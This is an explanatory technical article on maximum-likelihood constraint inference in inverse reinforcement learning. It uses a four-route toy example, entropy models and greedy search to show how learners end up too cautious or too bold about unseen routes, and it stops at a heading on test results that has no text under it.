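# Maximum-likelihood trajectory matching in inverse reinforcement learning, and the balance between caution and high-reward but possibly unsafe behaviour

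## What is the learner given, and what must it work out?

Maximum-likelihood trajectory matching trains a machine to do a task from records of an expert doing it. The learner adjusts its behaviour, or its estimate of the rules behind the expert's behaviour, to make the expert's recorded runs as probable as possible. The method belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers what produced an observed behaviour. In safety problems, the expert follows unwritten rules and the records contain only safe runs, so the learner must work out how far it may depart from those runs. If it stays too close to them, it gives up other safe behaviour, but straying too far may lead it to do something dangerous that the expert avoided for good reason.

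Unwritten rules of this sort are common. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, imagine telling a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You wouldn't bother to add that they shouldn't break the plates, and a household robot would need the same understanding for every task it does there. Other rules are hard to write down. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of the gap a driver leaves when merging onto a highway, which can be smaller in slow, dense traffic but must be larger when the weather is bad and the cars are moving fast.

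### States, actions, rewards and costs

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a sequence of choices. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car, and an action is something the learner can do in that state, such as braking. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by an expert who respects the safety rules.

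Each step earns a reward r(s, a), the score for doing the task. The reward does not count safety. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total for a trajectory is

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With a discount of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after two steps adds 0.81 to the total reward. The states, actions, reward, discount and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Solving the process means finding a policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

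A constraint is a set of states or actions that the expert must avoid, or a limit on total cost. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a general model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car may face a speed limit of 100 km/h, which forbids some states, and have an engine that manages only 4 m/s², which rules out some actions. The general model includes neither constraint.

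A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) for breaking a safety constraint, and a cost budget d. The policy must maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below d. Costs are never negative, so a budget of zero gives a hard constraint, under which no run may include a step with positive cost. A budget above zero gives a soft constraint. Liu and colleagues note that this limits only the average cost, so a policy may still enter very costly states if it does so rarely enough.

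In the inverse problem the learner never sees the cost. Researchers keep it back and use it afterwards to grade what the learner does.

### Four routes to one goal

A robot has to get from a start to a goal by one of four routes. The routes share no steps, the robot's actions always have the intended result, and there is no discounting, so each route has one fixed reward.

| Route | Reward | Safe? | Demonstrated? |
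|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 4 | No | No |
| Expert's route | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Spare route | 2 | Yes | No |
| Slow route | 1 | Yes | No |

The learner has the rewards and the demonstrations but not the safety column. It must fill in that column, or at least find a policy that would be acceptable under the missing values. The expert's choice makes sense once the column is visible, because 3 is the highest reward possible without taking the shortcut.

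In the four-route example, suppose the shortcut uses 1 unit of the budget and the other routes use none. With a budget of 0, the best policy always takes the expert's route. With a budget of 0.1, it takes the shortcut one time in ten and the expert's route otherwise, earning 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.1 on average. The expert's budget is 0.

### Copying actions, inferring rewards, inferring constraints

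The most direct way to use demonstrations is to copy the actions in them. Behaviour cloning, the standard form of imitation, treats the expert's action in each demonstrated state as correct and trains a policy to reproduce it. It needs no reward, but it can fail in states the demonstrations don't cover. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe how small errors add up during a run until the robot is in states that the expert rarely or never visited. In their example of a robot learning to drive across a city, cloning can teach it to turn right at a particular intersection, but may fail at an intersection the expert never reached.

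Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward instead. In the same city, the learner might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and could then plan a good route through streets that no demonstration included. Scobee and Sastry trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which functions a given control law optimises, and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who extended it to Markov decision processes in 2000.

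In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner starts with a known reward and must find the constraints, or a policy that respects them. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes finding the constraints from a known objective as complementary to finding the objective from known constraints. The task often supplies the reward, as when the aim is to reach a goal quickly. Scobee and Sastry also used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used that reward to detect an obstacle from the way people walked when it was present.

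Chou and colleagues argue that constraints need separate treatment because a self-driving car must avoid collisions outright, which a penalty in the reward does not guarantee. Liu and colleagues make a sharper argument using two paths worth 10 and 9, and it also applies to the four routes. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the shortcut's reward to 2.5, below the expert's 3, so it keeps the robot off the shortcut and explains the demonstrations as well as a prohibition does. But if roadworks then reduce the expert's route to 2.2, the penalised shortcut becomes the best choice and the robot takes it, whereas a prohibition would keep it on the expert's route. A larger penalty would have prevented this, but the demonstrations don't determine the penalty's size, since any value above 1 fits them.

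Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, study a version of the problem in which the learner has particularly little information. It has the reward function and a set of safe, optimal expert trajectories, but it does not know the constraint or how the world responds to its actions, and it has no examples of unsafe behaviour. Many other methods also let the learner experiment, but outside a simulator this may break the constraints it is trying to find.

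### Why the demonstrations do not settle the matter

Inverse problems of this kind have many possible answers. As an extreme case, Scobee and Sastry mention that if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for all the rewards the expert might be optimising.

Even complete knowledge of the expert's policy would not identify a single reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for experts whose choices include some randomness. Ignoring steps the expert would never take, two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by "potential shaping". Potential shaping assigns a number to every state, then adds to each step's reward the number of the state it leaves minus the expected number of the state it enters. These additions cancel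 along a route, so all routes from the same start gain the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

Fixing the reward removes that ambiguity and leaves another. Liu and colleagues draw one expert path across a grid together with three different forbidden regions, each of which explains it. For the four routes it is possible to count. A rule that forbids some routes and allows the rest can take 16 forms. The demonstrations show that the expert's route is allowed, which leaves 8. If the expert earns as much as the rules permit, the shortcut must be forbidden, and that leaves 4. (This last step leans on the expert being that good. Someone who settles for a decent route might have ignored a perfectly safe shortcut.)

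The four remaining rules differ on the spare route and the slow route. More demonstrations from the same expert will not help the learner choose between them, because an expert who can earn 3 has no reason to take a route worth 2 or 1, whether or not it is safe. Kim and colleagues make the general point that when two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to break the tie.

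Researchers often break the tie by convention. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of forbidden steps that explains the expert's behaviour, so they don't forbid additional steps based on behaviour that earns less than the expert's. For the four routes, this correctly forbids only the shortcut, but it would still forbid only the shortcut if the slow route were also unsafe because it ran along the edge of a cliff.

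### Too cautious or too bold

The learner can be too cautious and avoid the spare and slow routes along with the shortcut, because the expert took none of them. Such a learner is usually called conservative. The learner can also be too bold and take the shortcut, because 4 is more than 3 and no demonstration marks the shortcut as dangerous.

Excessive caution does no harm while the expert's route is open, since that is the best safe route. If that route is closed, the conservative robot stands still, even though two safe ways to the goal remain. If the task changes so that the spare route is worth 5, the robot keeps earning 3. Kim and colleagues expect such a cautious constraint to generalise poorly to new rewards, because it forbids everything the expert did not do, not only what is unsafe. An overly bold robot, by contrast, does harm the first time it takes the shortcut.

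Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, encountered the cautious error on a six-by-six grid. They simulated two kinds of expert, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, and drew ten trajectories from each. Water tiles were off limits to both. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that were safe but not on either expert's route.

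The balance is hard to strike because the shortcut, the spare route and the slow route are all absent from the demonstrations. A learner that distrusts every absent route becomes conservative, while one that trusts them all takes the shortcut. The learner can tell the three apart only by using the known reward. A reward above the expert's is a reason to suspect a route, but it also leads a reward-maximising policy to take that route.

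In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) seek a policy that makes the demonstrated trajectories as likely as possible without becoming conservative or making high-reward trajectories with potentially unsafe steps much more likely. Their method, SafeQIL, sets this balance step by step instead of judging whole trajectories.

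## What does it mean to maximise the likelihood of demonstrated trajectories?

To make the demonstrated trajectories as likely as possible, a learner first needs a model that gives every trajectory a probability. The usual model comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues. For a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ), the probability is

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z

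where the normaliser Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all the trajectories the model allows. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by exp(β). The optimality parameter β expresses how strongly the expert prefers higher reward. An expert with β = 0 picks trajectories at random, and as β grows towards infinity the expert always takes the best one.

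The original formula has no separate β because Ziebart and colleagues were estimating the reward, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. When the learner already knows the reward, β becomes a separate assumption about the expert.

With β = 1, the four routes come out like this:

| Route | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 4 | 54.6 | 0.64 |
| Expert's route | 3 | 20.1 | 0.24 |
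| Spare route | 2 | 7.4 | 0.09 |
| Slow route | 1 | 2.7 | 0.03 |

The normaliser is 84.8. The expert takes the same route every time, but the model gives that route a probability of 0.24 and the shortcut 0.64. The fit gets worse if we assume a better expert. At β = 2, the probability of the expert's route falls to 0.12 and that of the shortcut rises to 0.86.

### Where the formula comes from

Ziebart and colleagues describe a trajectory by its features, such as the miles driven on each type of road. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · f(τ). They require the model's average features to match those of the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories meet this requirement, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. This avoids adding any preference between trajectories that isn't based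 on their features.

The exponential follows from a short calculation. Attach a weight w to the feature requirement and a multiplier λ to the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, then set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

−ln P(τ) − 1 + λ + w · f(τ) = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives a constant times exp(w · f(τ)), which is the model above with β folded into the weights.

### The gradient

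Learners work with the logarithm of the likelihood, because it turns a product over demonstrations into a sum. If f̄ stands for the average features of the demonstrations, the log-likelihood per demonstration is

L(w) = w · f̄ − ln Z(w)

The derivative of ln Z is the model's own average of the features, so the gradient is

∇L(w) = f̄ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or demonstrated features minus expected features. Following it raises the reward of whatever the expert does more often than the model predicts, and lowers the reward of whatever the expert does less often.

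If the learner can adjust the reward of each of the four routes separately, the gradient is +0.76 for the expert's route, −0.64 for the shortcut, −0.09 for the spare route and −0.03 for the slow one. A single step of size 1 raises the probability of the expert's route from 0.24 to 0.53. The shortcut's reward falls most because the model had given that route the most probability; its danger doesn't affect the gradient. The rewards of the spare and slow routes also fall, although both routes are safe. Further steps produce the cautious error by moving almost all the probability to the expert's route.

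A learner can make the bold error when it has less to adjust. Suppose the four rewards are fixed and the learner can tune only β. Total reward is then the only feature, and the gradient is zero when the model's average reward equals the expert's, which is 3. This happens at β ≈ 0.42. The expert's route then has a probability of 0.28, the highest this model can give it, while the shortcut has a probability of 0.42. The averages match because the shortcut's higher reward offsets the lower rewards of the other two routes.

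This second case shows the limit of one of the method's guarantees. Ziebart and colleagues note that once the features match, the learner performs as well as the expert whatever the true weights are. This would hold for a hidden penalty only if the penalty were a weighted sum of the same features. Here it isn't, and a robot with perfectly matched features takes the shortcut about two times in five.

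### From four routes to a city

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of over 300,000 segments. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so there are too many to sum individually. Their algorithm instead works backwards from the destination, computing each segment's normaliser from the normalisers of the segments that can follow it. Comparing these normalisers gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass then uses the probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each segment, which is enough to compute the gradient.

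The model described each path by 22 features and was tested on 7,403 trips held back from fitting. On average, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. This is decent evidence that the model predicts ordinary driving, although the worst result of a wrong prediction in this test is a detour.

To save time, they also limited the normaliser to a class of reasonably good paths. A path left out of the normaliser has probability zero, and constraint inference also forbids paths by leaving them out.

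### Likelihood takes no account of severity

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. From the demonstrations to the model, it is

D = Σ P_demo(τ) ln [P_demo(τ) / P(τ)]

The sum splits into a part that depends only on the demonstrations and the average of −ln P(τ) over them. The learner cannot change the first part, so maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising this divergence. In the four-route example, every demonstration follows one route, so the first part is zero and the divergence is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4.

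Now suppose the shortcut destroys the robot. One model splits its probability equally between the expert's route and the shortcut, and has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 per demonstration. Another gives the expert's route 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 between the spare and slow routes, which are both safe, and has a loss of 0.92. Maximum likelihood selects the first model, under which the robot is destroyed half the time. The divergence weights each trajectory's term by how often it was demonstrated, and the shortcut was never demonstrated, so its outcome doesn't affect the loss.

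Maximising likelihood barely penalises a small probability of dangerous behaviour. A model that takes the expert's route 99 times in 100 and a fatal shortcut once loses about 0.01 in log-likelihood per demonstration. After 100 demonstrations its likelihood is still 0.37, against 1 for a model that never takes the shortcut. The likelihoods differ by a factor of less than three, which is weak evidence for ruling out the shortcut.

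Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over the model's trajectories, doesn't solve this. The reversed divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to a route outside the demonstrations, so it rules out both the spare route and the shortcut.

Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the exponential model can treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes, because it gives every possible demonstration a nonzero probability. This is useful with human experts, who often fall short of the best choice. The drawback for safety is that every dangerous trajectory in the normaliser also keeps some probability, as long as rewards and β are finite.

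### Fitting a reward, a constraint or Q values

A learner can maximise likelihood by fitting a reward or a constraint. Fitting a reward means adjusting the weights on the features, or the parameters of a neural network that computes the reward. The original entropy argument no longer applies with a network, though Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice. Fitting a constraint keeps the reward fixed and changes which trajectories the normaliser includes.

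A third option is to fit Q values, where the Q value of an action in a state is the expected total of future rewards after taking it. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), Chen, Zou and colleagues show that two well-known imitation methods of this kind, SQIL and IQ-Learn, maximise versions of the same likelihood. Fitting Q values takes less computation because they determine the policy directly, without a separate round of training. But Q values depend on both the reward and how the world responds to actions, so they carry over less well when that response changes.

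Fitting Q values also makes it natural to score single actions instead of whole trajectories. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) uses a model in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/η). The temperature η is the inverse of β, so a low η means high confidence in the expert. The learner multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrated actions, so it can also use fragments of trajectories.

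Ratia and colleagues rewrite this objective as a sum that weights each state by how often the expert visited it. A state the expert never visited has zero weight, so the policy could do anything there, even something disastrous, without changing the likelihood, unless that state shares parameters with states the expert did visit.

Scoring individual actions instead of whole trajectories can also change the probabilities a model assigns. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same road. Their trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses one action at a time, using the value of the best continuation, gives one half to the route with its own first road and one quarter to each of the others. The two models agree if the Q value also counts how many good continuations an action leaves open, as the "soft" Q values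 below do.

### When actions have uncertain results

The trajectory formula is exact only in a deterministic world, where each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. For worlds with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues offered an approximation that multiplies exp(R(τ)) by the probability of each transition in the trajectory. They assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues still give this version in their 2026 textbook.

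The approximation can favour a risky option even when its average reward is much lower. Suppose a robot can choose between a certain reward of 3 and a bridge that holds one time in ten. The robot earns 6 if the bridge holds and nothing otherwise, so the bridge is worth 0.6 on average. The approximate formula gives the certain route a weight of exp(3) = 20.1 and the successful crossing a weight of 0.1 × exp(6) = 40.3. The failed crossing adds 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, so the robot chooses the bridge with a probability of 0.67.

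The formula takes the exponential before it averages over outcomes, which magnifies the lucky outcome. Gleave and Toyer explain that a trajectory can have an arbitrarily high likelihood if its reward is high enough, however much luck it needs. They trace the bias to the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the robot's choices. Maximising this entropy favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the unwanted part, which comes from the world's randomness, "bonus entropy". *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) describes a further difficulty. The best distribution over whole paths may not factor into a policy and the world's own transition probabilities, in which case no robot could produce it.

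In 2010 Ziebart and two of his 2008 co-authors, Bagnell and Dey, replaced this with causal entropy, which adds up only the randomness of the action choices, each given what the robot knows at that moment. The resulting policy comes from three equations, with β again folded into the reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′) over possible next states s′

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions

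π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The learner works backwards from the end of the task, and now averages over random outcomes before applying the exponential. The bridge gets a Q value of 0.6, compared with 3 for the certain route, and its probability drops from 0.67 to 0.08. In a deterministic world there is nothing to average, so the model is identical to the one from 2008, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

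The difference matters for inferring constraints as well as for acting. The approximate formula gives a very low probability to an expert never crossing the bridge, so a learner might conclude that some rule forbids crossing it. Under causal entropy, the low average reward of crossing is enough to explain why the expert avoids it.

### How learners maximise the likelihood now

Each change to the reward changes the best policy, and the gradient depends on that policy. The older approach trains a new policy to completion after every reward update. Many later methods train the two adversarially, updating the reward to separate the expert from the learner and the policy to close the gap, but this training is often unstable. More recent methods alternate one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward.

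Chen and colleagues connect these approaches through an identity: the log-likelihood equals the expert's expected return minus the learner's, both under the current reward estimate, with the learner's entropy counted as part of its return. The identity holds in the four-route example, where neither side includes the hidden cost. At β = 1, the learner's average reward of 3.49 and entropy of 0.95 give it a return of 4.44. The expert's return is 3, so the log-likelihood is 3 − 4.44 = −1.44.

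An ordinary gradient step can overshoot and make the demonstrations less likely. Trust Region Reward Optimization, proposed by Chen and colleagues, prevents this by limiting how far the reward may move. It estimates the likelihood of the demonstrations under a new reward as if the policy stayed the same, then subtracts a penalty, C × ε, where ε is the largest change in reward for any state and action and C is a constant they derive. The result is a lower bound on the true likelihood, and the two are equal when the reward doesn't change. Choosing the reward that maximises this bound therefore can't lower the likelihood. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, bounded rewards and a policy that is exactly optimal after each update.

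In practice the constant C is far too large. For CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, it is about 111,000, which allows only tiny changes in the reward. Training with this constant ended at a score of 19, compared with 314 when Chen and colleagues let the penalty adapt during training. Their practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization, uses the adaptive penalty and only approximately optimal policies, so the strict guarantee no longer holds.

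They tested that algorithm on nine simulated robot tasks, using one expert trajectory for eight of them and ten for the ninth. It scored higher than every competing method on all but one task. On a four-legged walking task it scored 5,967, about the same as the expert's 5,926, but on a task of turning a pen in a robotic hand it scored 254 against the expert's 1,063. These results support the claim that the method is good at recovering rewards and imitating experts. They provide little evidence about safety, because Chen and colleagues scored the tasks on reward alone.

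Even the strict guarantee would not make a learner steadily safer, because likelihood rises when the learner moves from the model that spreads a probability of 0.6 over the two safe routes to the one that takes the fatal shortcut half the time. The algorithm also has to run its current policy to estimate the gradient. Offline methods avoid these runs by maximising likelihood from recorded data alone.

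## Why does a high-reward route that no expert took look forbidden?

If an expert could have earned more reward and didn't, something probably stopped them. In the four-route example, the shortcut looks forbidden because it is worth 4 and the expert took a route worth 3. A learner can apply the same reasoning to every higher-reward route that the expert didn't take.

### What follows if the expert is perfect

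Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm in 2018. Their robot tries to keep some quantity low, such as the length of its path. Some paths may have the same start and goal as the demonstration, obey the known limits on how the robot moves, and still be shorter. If the expert is perfect, every such path must break the unknown constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

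Finding such paths is the hard part. Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling, which starts from a point in the set of better paths, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set, and repeats. They then divide the space into cells and look for a way to label each cell safe or unsafe so that every cell on a demonstration is safe and every better path contains at least one unsafe cell.

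If a better path crosses ten cells that no demonstration visited, we can infer only that at least one of them is unsafe. This rules out just one of the 1,024 possible safe/unsafe labellings, the one in which all ten are safe. So Chou and colleagues also vary one point of a demonstration at a time and hold the rest fixed. If the altered path is better, the new point must be unsafe.

They tested the reasoning on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. The 25 cells can be labelled safe or unsafe in 2²⁵ ways, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations alone left 256 possible labellings, and adding the better paths that the expert had not taken left 3. Those three differed in two cells, at least one of which had to be unsafe. No task on the grid had a shorter path through only one of those two cells, so more demonstrations of shortest paths could not have shown which labelling was correct.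 Choosing demonstrations carefully can help on larger problems. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), which builds on later work by Chou, presents a method for requesting demonstrations from the expert that would reduce the uncertainty.

Even with a perfect expert, the learner can be certain about only a thin layer of the unsafe region. Chou and colleagues prove that every cell the learner can prove unsafe lies no farther from the region's edge than the robot can move in one step. In their experiments, the proven part was often much smaller than the true region. For example, the learner can prove nothing along a long straight wall, because no shorter path enters the wall at a single point and comes out again.

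The learner also can't deduce anything about the spare and slow routes, since a perfect expert has no use for either. Scobee and Sastry point out that when several unsafe regions fit the evidence, Chou's method lets the user supply a ranking but doesn't determine which ranking is best. They proposed ranking the regions by likelihood.

### Removing probability without removing a demonstration

Scobee and Sastry start from the exponential model and add a set C of forbidden steps. A trajectory that contains a forbidden step gets probability zero. Any other trajectory gets

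P(τ | C) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z(C)

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R) over only the trajectories that C allows. If forbidding some steps leaves a state with no permitted action, they also forbid the steps that lead into it, and continue until no such dead end remains.

The likelihood of N independent demonstrations is the product of their probabilities:

exp(β × total reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)ᴺ

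This holds as long as C allows every demonstration; otherwise the likelihood is zero. The learner is given the reward and the demonstrations, which fix the numerator, so C affects only the normaliser, Z(C). The most likely constraint is therefore the one that makes Z(C) smallest without excluding a demonstration.

The same condition has a more intuitive form. Let p be the total probability that the model gave to the newly forbidden trajectories before the learner forbade them. Forbidding them shrinks the normaliser to (1 − p) times its old value, so the log-likelihood of each demonstration rises by

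gain = −ln(1 − p)

The best constraint removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. Forbidding the shortcut removes a probability of 0.64 and raises the log-likelihood by 1.03 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

The goal is to find the constraints that are most probable given the demonstrations, but the likelihood measures how probable the demonstrations are given the constraints. Scobee and Sastry treat the two as equivalent by assuming that every set of constraints was equally probable beforehand. This gives a rule that forbids almost everything the same prior probability as a rule that forbids one cell, and leaves nothing in the formula to limit caution.

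### The greedy search and its guarantee

On a real map, many routes pass through the same cell, and forbidding the cell removes them all. To find p for a cell, the learner needs the share of trajectories that enter it at least once. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm gives the expected number of visits, which counts a trajectory twice if it crosses the cell twice. Scobee and Sastry changed the forward pass so that it counts each trajectory only once for each state, action or feature the trajectory uses. One run scores every candidate constraint on the same scale, whether it forbids a place, a manoeuvre or a type of terrain.

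A good explanation may need several constraints, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, so trying them all takes too long. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability. This search is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step without looking further ahead.

The greedy search can miss the best combination of cells. Suppose cell A would remove 0.40 of the probability and cell B a different 0.40. Cell C would remove 0.50, of which A also covers 0.25 and B the other 0.25. The greedy search takes C first, and then A or B adds only 0.15, for a total of 0.65. Choosing A and B would have removed 0.80.

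Such losses have a limit. After i steps, the greedy search has removed at least

1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. That is all of it after one step, 75% after two and 70% after three, and the figure never falls below 63%. Scobee and Sastry take this bound from the maximum coverage problem, in which one chooses a fixed number of overlapping sets to cover as much as possible. The guarantee concerns only how much probability the search removes. A search could meet it at every step while forbidding nothing but safe routes.

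### Likelihood gives no reason to stop

The four routes share no steps, so here the greedy search is also the best search. With β = 1 it proceeds as follows:

| Newly forbidden | Probability of the expert's route | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | – |
| Shortcut | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Spare route | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Slow route | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Every step, including the two that forbid safe routes, makes the demonstrations more likely. The likelihood reaches its maximum of 1 when the expert's route is the only one left.

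Scobee and Sastry state the general result that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the optimum is always to forbid every combination that does not appear in the demonstrations. This is because forbidding an undemonstrated step can shrink the normaliser Z but can't enlarge it, and no other term in the formula changes. Liu and colleagues describe the same effect for worlds with random outcomes, where a larger set of constraints lowers the soft value V of the starting state, which corresponds to ln Z.

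McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) found in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* that maximising likelihood also makes the learner cautious about risk. When actions can go wrong, an expert may accept a small chance of landing in a dangerous state, so each constraint sets the maximum chance an action may have of ending in a given state. Lowering this maximum never reduces the likelihood as long as the demonstrations are still allowed, so the learner should pick the lowest value that allows them. McPherson and colleagues make one exception, keeping the maximum high enough that every state leading to the dangerous one has at least one allowed action. If the riskiest step the expert took had a 10% chance of ending in the dangerous state, the learner sets the maximum at 10%, even if the expert would have accepted 20%.

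Scobee and Sastry consider three ways of avoiding the forbid-everything solution. The learner can choose from a library of plausible constraints drawn up from knowledge of the system. It can also add a penalty for the size of the constraint set, though this brings back the exponential number of combinations. They adopt the third option, which is to stop the greedy search early.

### The stopping threshold

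The search stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by no more than a chosen threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrations to the model. They avoid the probability of the whole set of demonstrations because it shrinks as the set grows, even if each demonstration is equally probable. The fall in divergence equals the gain per demonstration, so the table above shows where the search will stop. With a threshold of 0.5, the search forbids only the shortcut. With 0.2 it also forbids the spare route, and with 0.1 it forbids all three.

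The threshold therefore sets the balance between caution and boldness by determining how far down the reward ranking the search forbids undemonstrated routes. Among routes that share no steps, the model always gives more probability to the one with the higher reward, so the search forbids the undemonstrated ones starting with the highest reward. If the slow route is unsafe and the spare route is safe, any threshold that forbids the slow route also forbids the spare one.

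The demonstrations don't determine the right threshold either. In the example, any value from 0.28 up to 1.03 gives the correct answer. If the spare route were unsafe, the expert's behaviour and all the gains would be the same, but the right threshold would lie between 0.13 and 0.28. Choosing a threshold therefore means guessing how many of the unseen routes are dangerous.

The result also depends on how the map is divided into cells. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the spare and slow routes run through separate cells. The learner stops after forbidding the shortcut, because forbidding the spare route gains only 0.28. If a coarser map puts both routes in one cell, forbidding that cell gains 0.41, so the learner forbids both. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, advise making the candidate regions equal in size,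 because a larger region can "explain away" more of an expert's imperfect choices and so looks more likely to be forbidden than a small one.

Researchers still use this procedure. Shah and colleagues, whose algorithm marked safe tiles as forbidden on the grid with grass and rocks, run the same greedy search with the same kind of threshold. Their candidates are the states that no expert visited, and they say the threshold guards against fitting noise. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses the greedy method as the starting point for its neural version.

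### How good the learner thinks the expert is

The gains also depend on β:

| β | Shortcut | Spare route | Slow route | Forbidden at a threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 | All three |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.13 | Shortcut and spare route |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Shortcut only |

The learner is less cautious about low-reward routes when it assumes a better expert. At β = 2, it predicts that the expert will skip the spare route anyway, so that route's absence from the demonstrations needs little explanation. The shortcut's absence becomes much harder to explain without a rule. As β grows further, the gains for the spare and slow routes fall towards zero while the gain for the shortcut keeps rising. This agrees with the conclusion Chou and colleagues reach for a perfect expert. With a low β, the learner predicts that the expert will wander, so it treats almost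 every unvisited place as possibly forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry leave β out of most of their formulas by assuming that the reward already has the right scale. This obscures the effect of β, which matters as much as the threshold. If the reward is the negative of the distance travelled, measuring in feet instead of metres has the same effect as multiplying β by 3.3. In the four-route example, with a threshold of 0.1, a change of that size would make the learner forbid only the shortcut instead of all three routes.

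With β fixed, an expert who always takes the same route is harder to learn from than one who varies. Suppose the learner has correctly forbidden only the shortcut, and all 20 demonstrations follow the expert's route. At β = 1, the model gives the spare and slow routes a combined probability of about a third, so 20 identical demonstrations have a probability of 0.67²⁰, or about 0.0003. Forbidding those two routes as well raises this to 1, so maximum likelihood favours forbidding them even though both are safe. If the expert chose as the model assumes, the chance of never seeing the spare route in 20 runs would be about 0.004, and one appearance would prove it safe.

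Stocking and colleagues offer a way to express the learner's confidence in a single candidate constraint. Let q be the probability that a demonstration would enter the region if no constraint applied, and let P be the learner's belief in the constraint beforehand. After N demonstrations that stay out of the region, Bayes' rule gives

belief = P / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᴺ]

Once the learner has forbidden the shortcut, q is 0.24 for the spare route. Twenty identical demonstrations then raise the learner's belief that this safe route is forbidden from 50% to 99.6%. With β = 3.4, they raise it to only 66%, so the confidence is only as reliable as the assumption about the expert.

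Fitting β along with the constraints doesn't resolve the problem. If the learner forbids only the shortcut, raising β brings the likelihood of the 20 demonstrations arbitrarily close to 1. If it forbids all three routes, the likelihood is 1 for every β. A near-perfect expert with one constraint and a careless expert with three therefore explain the demonstrations almost equally well, but the first explanation allows both safe alternatives and the second forbids them. The learner needs separate evidence about the expert's skill, such as runs of a task to which the constraint doesn't apply.

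### How the method did in tests

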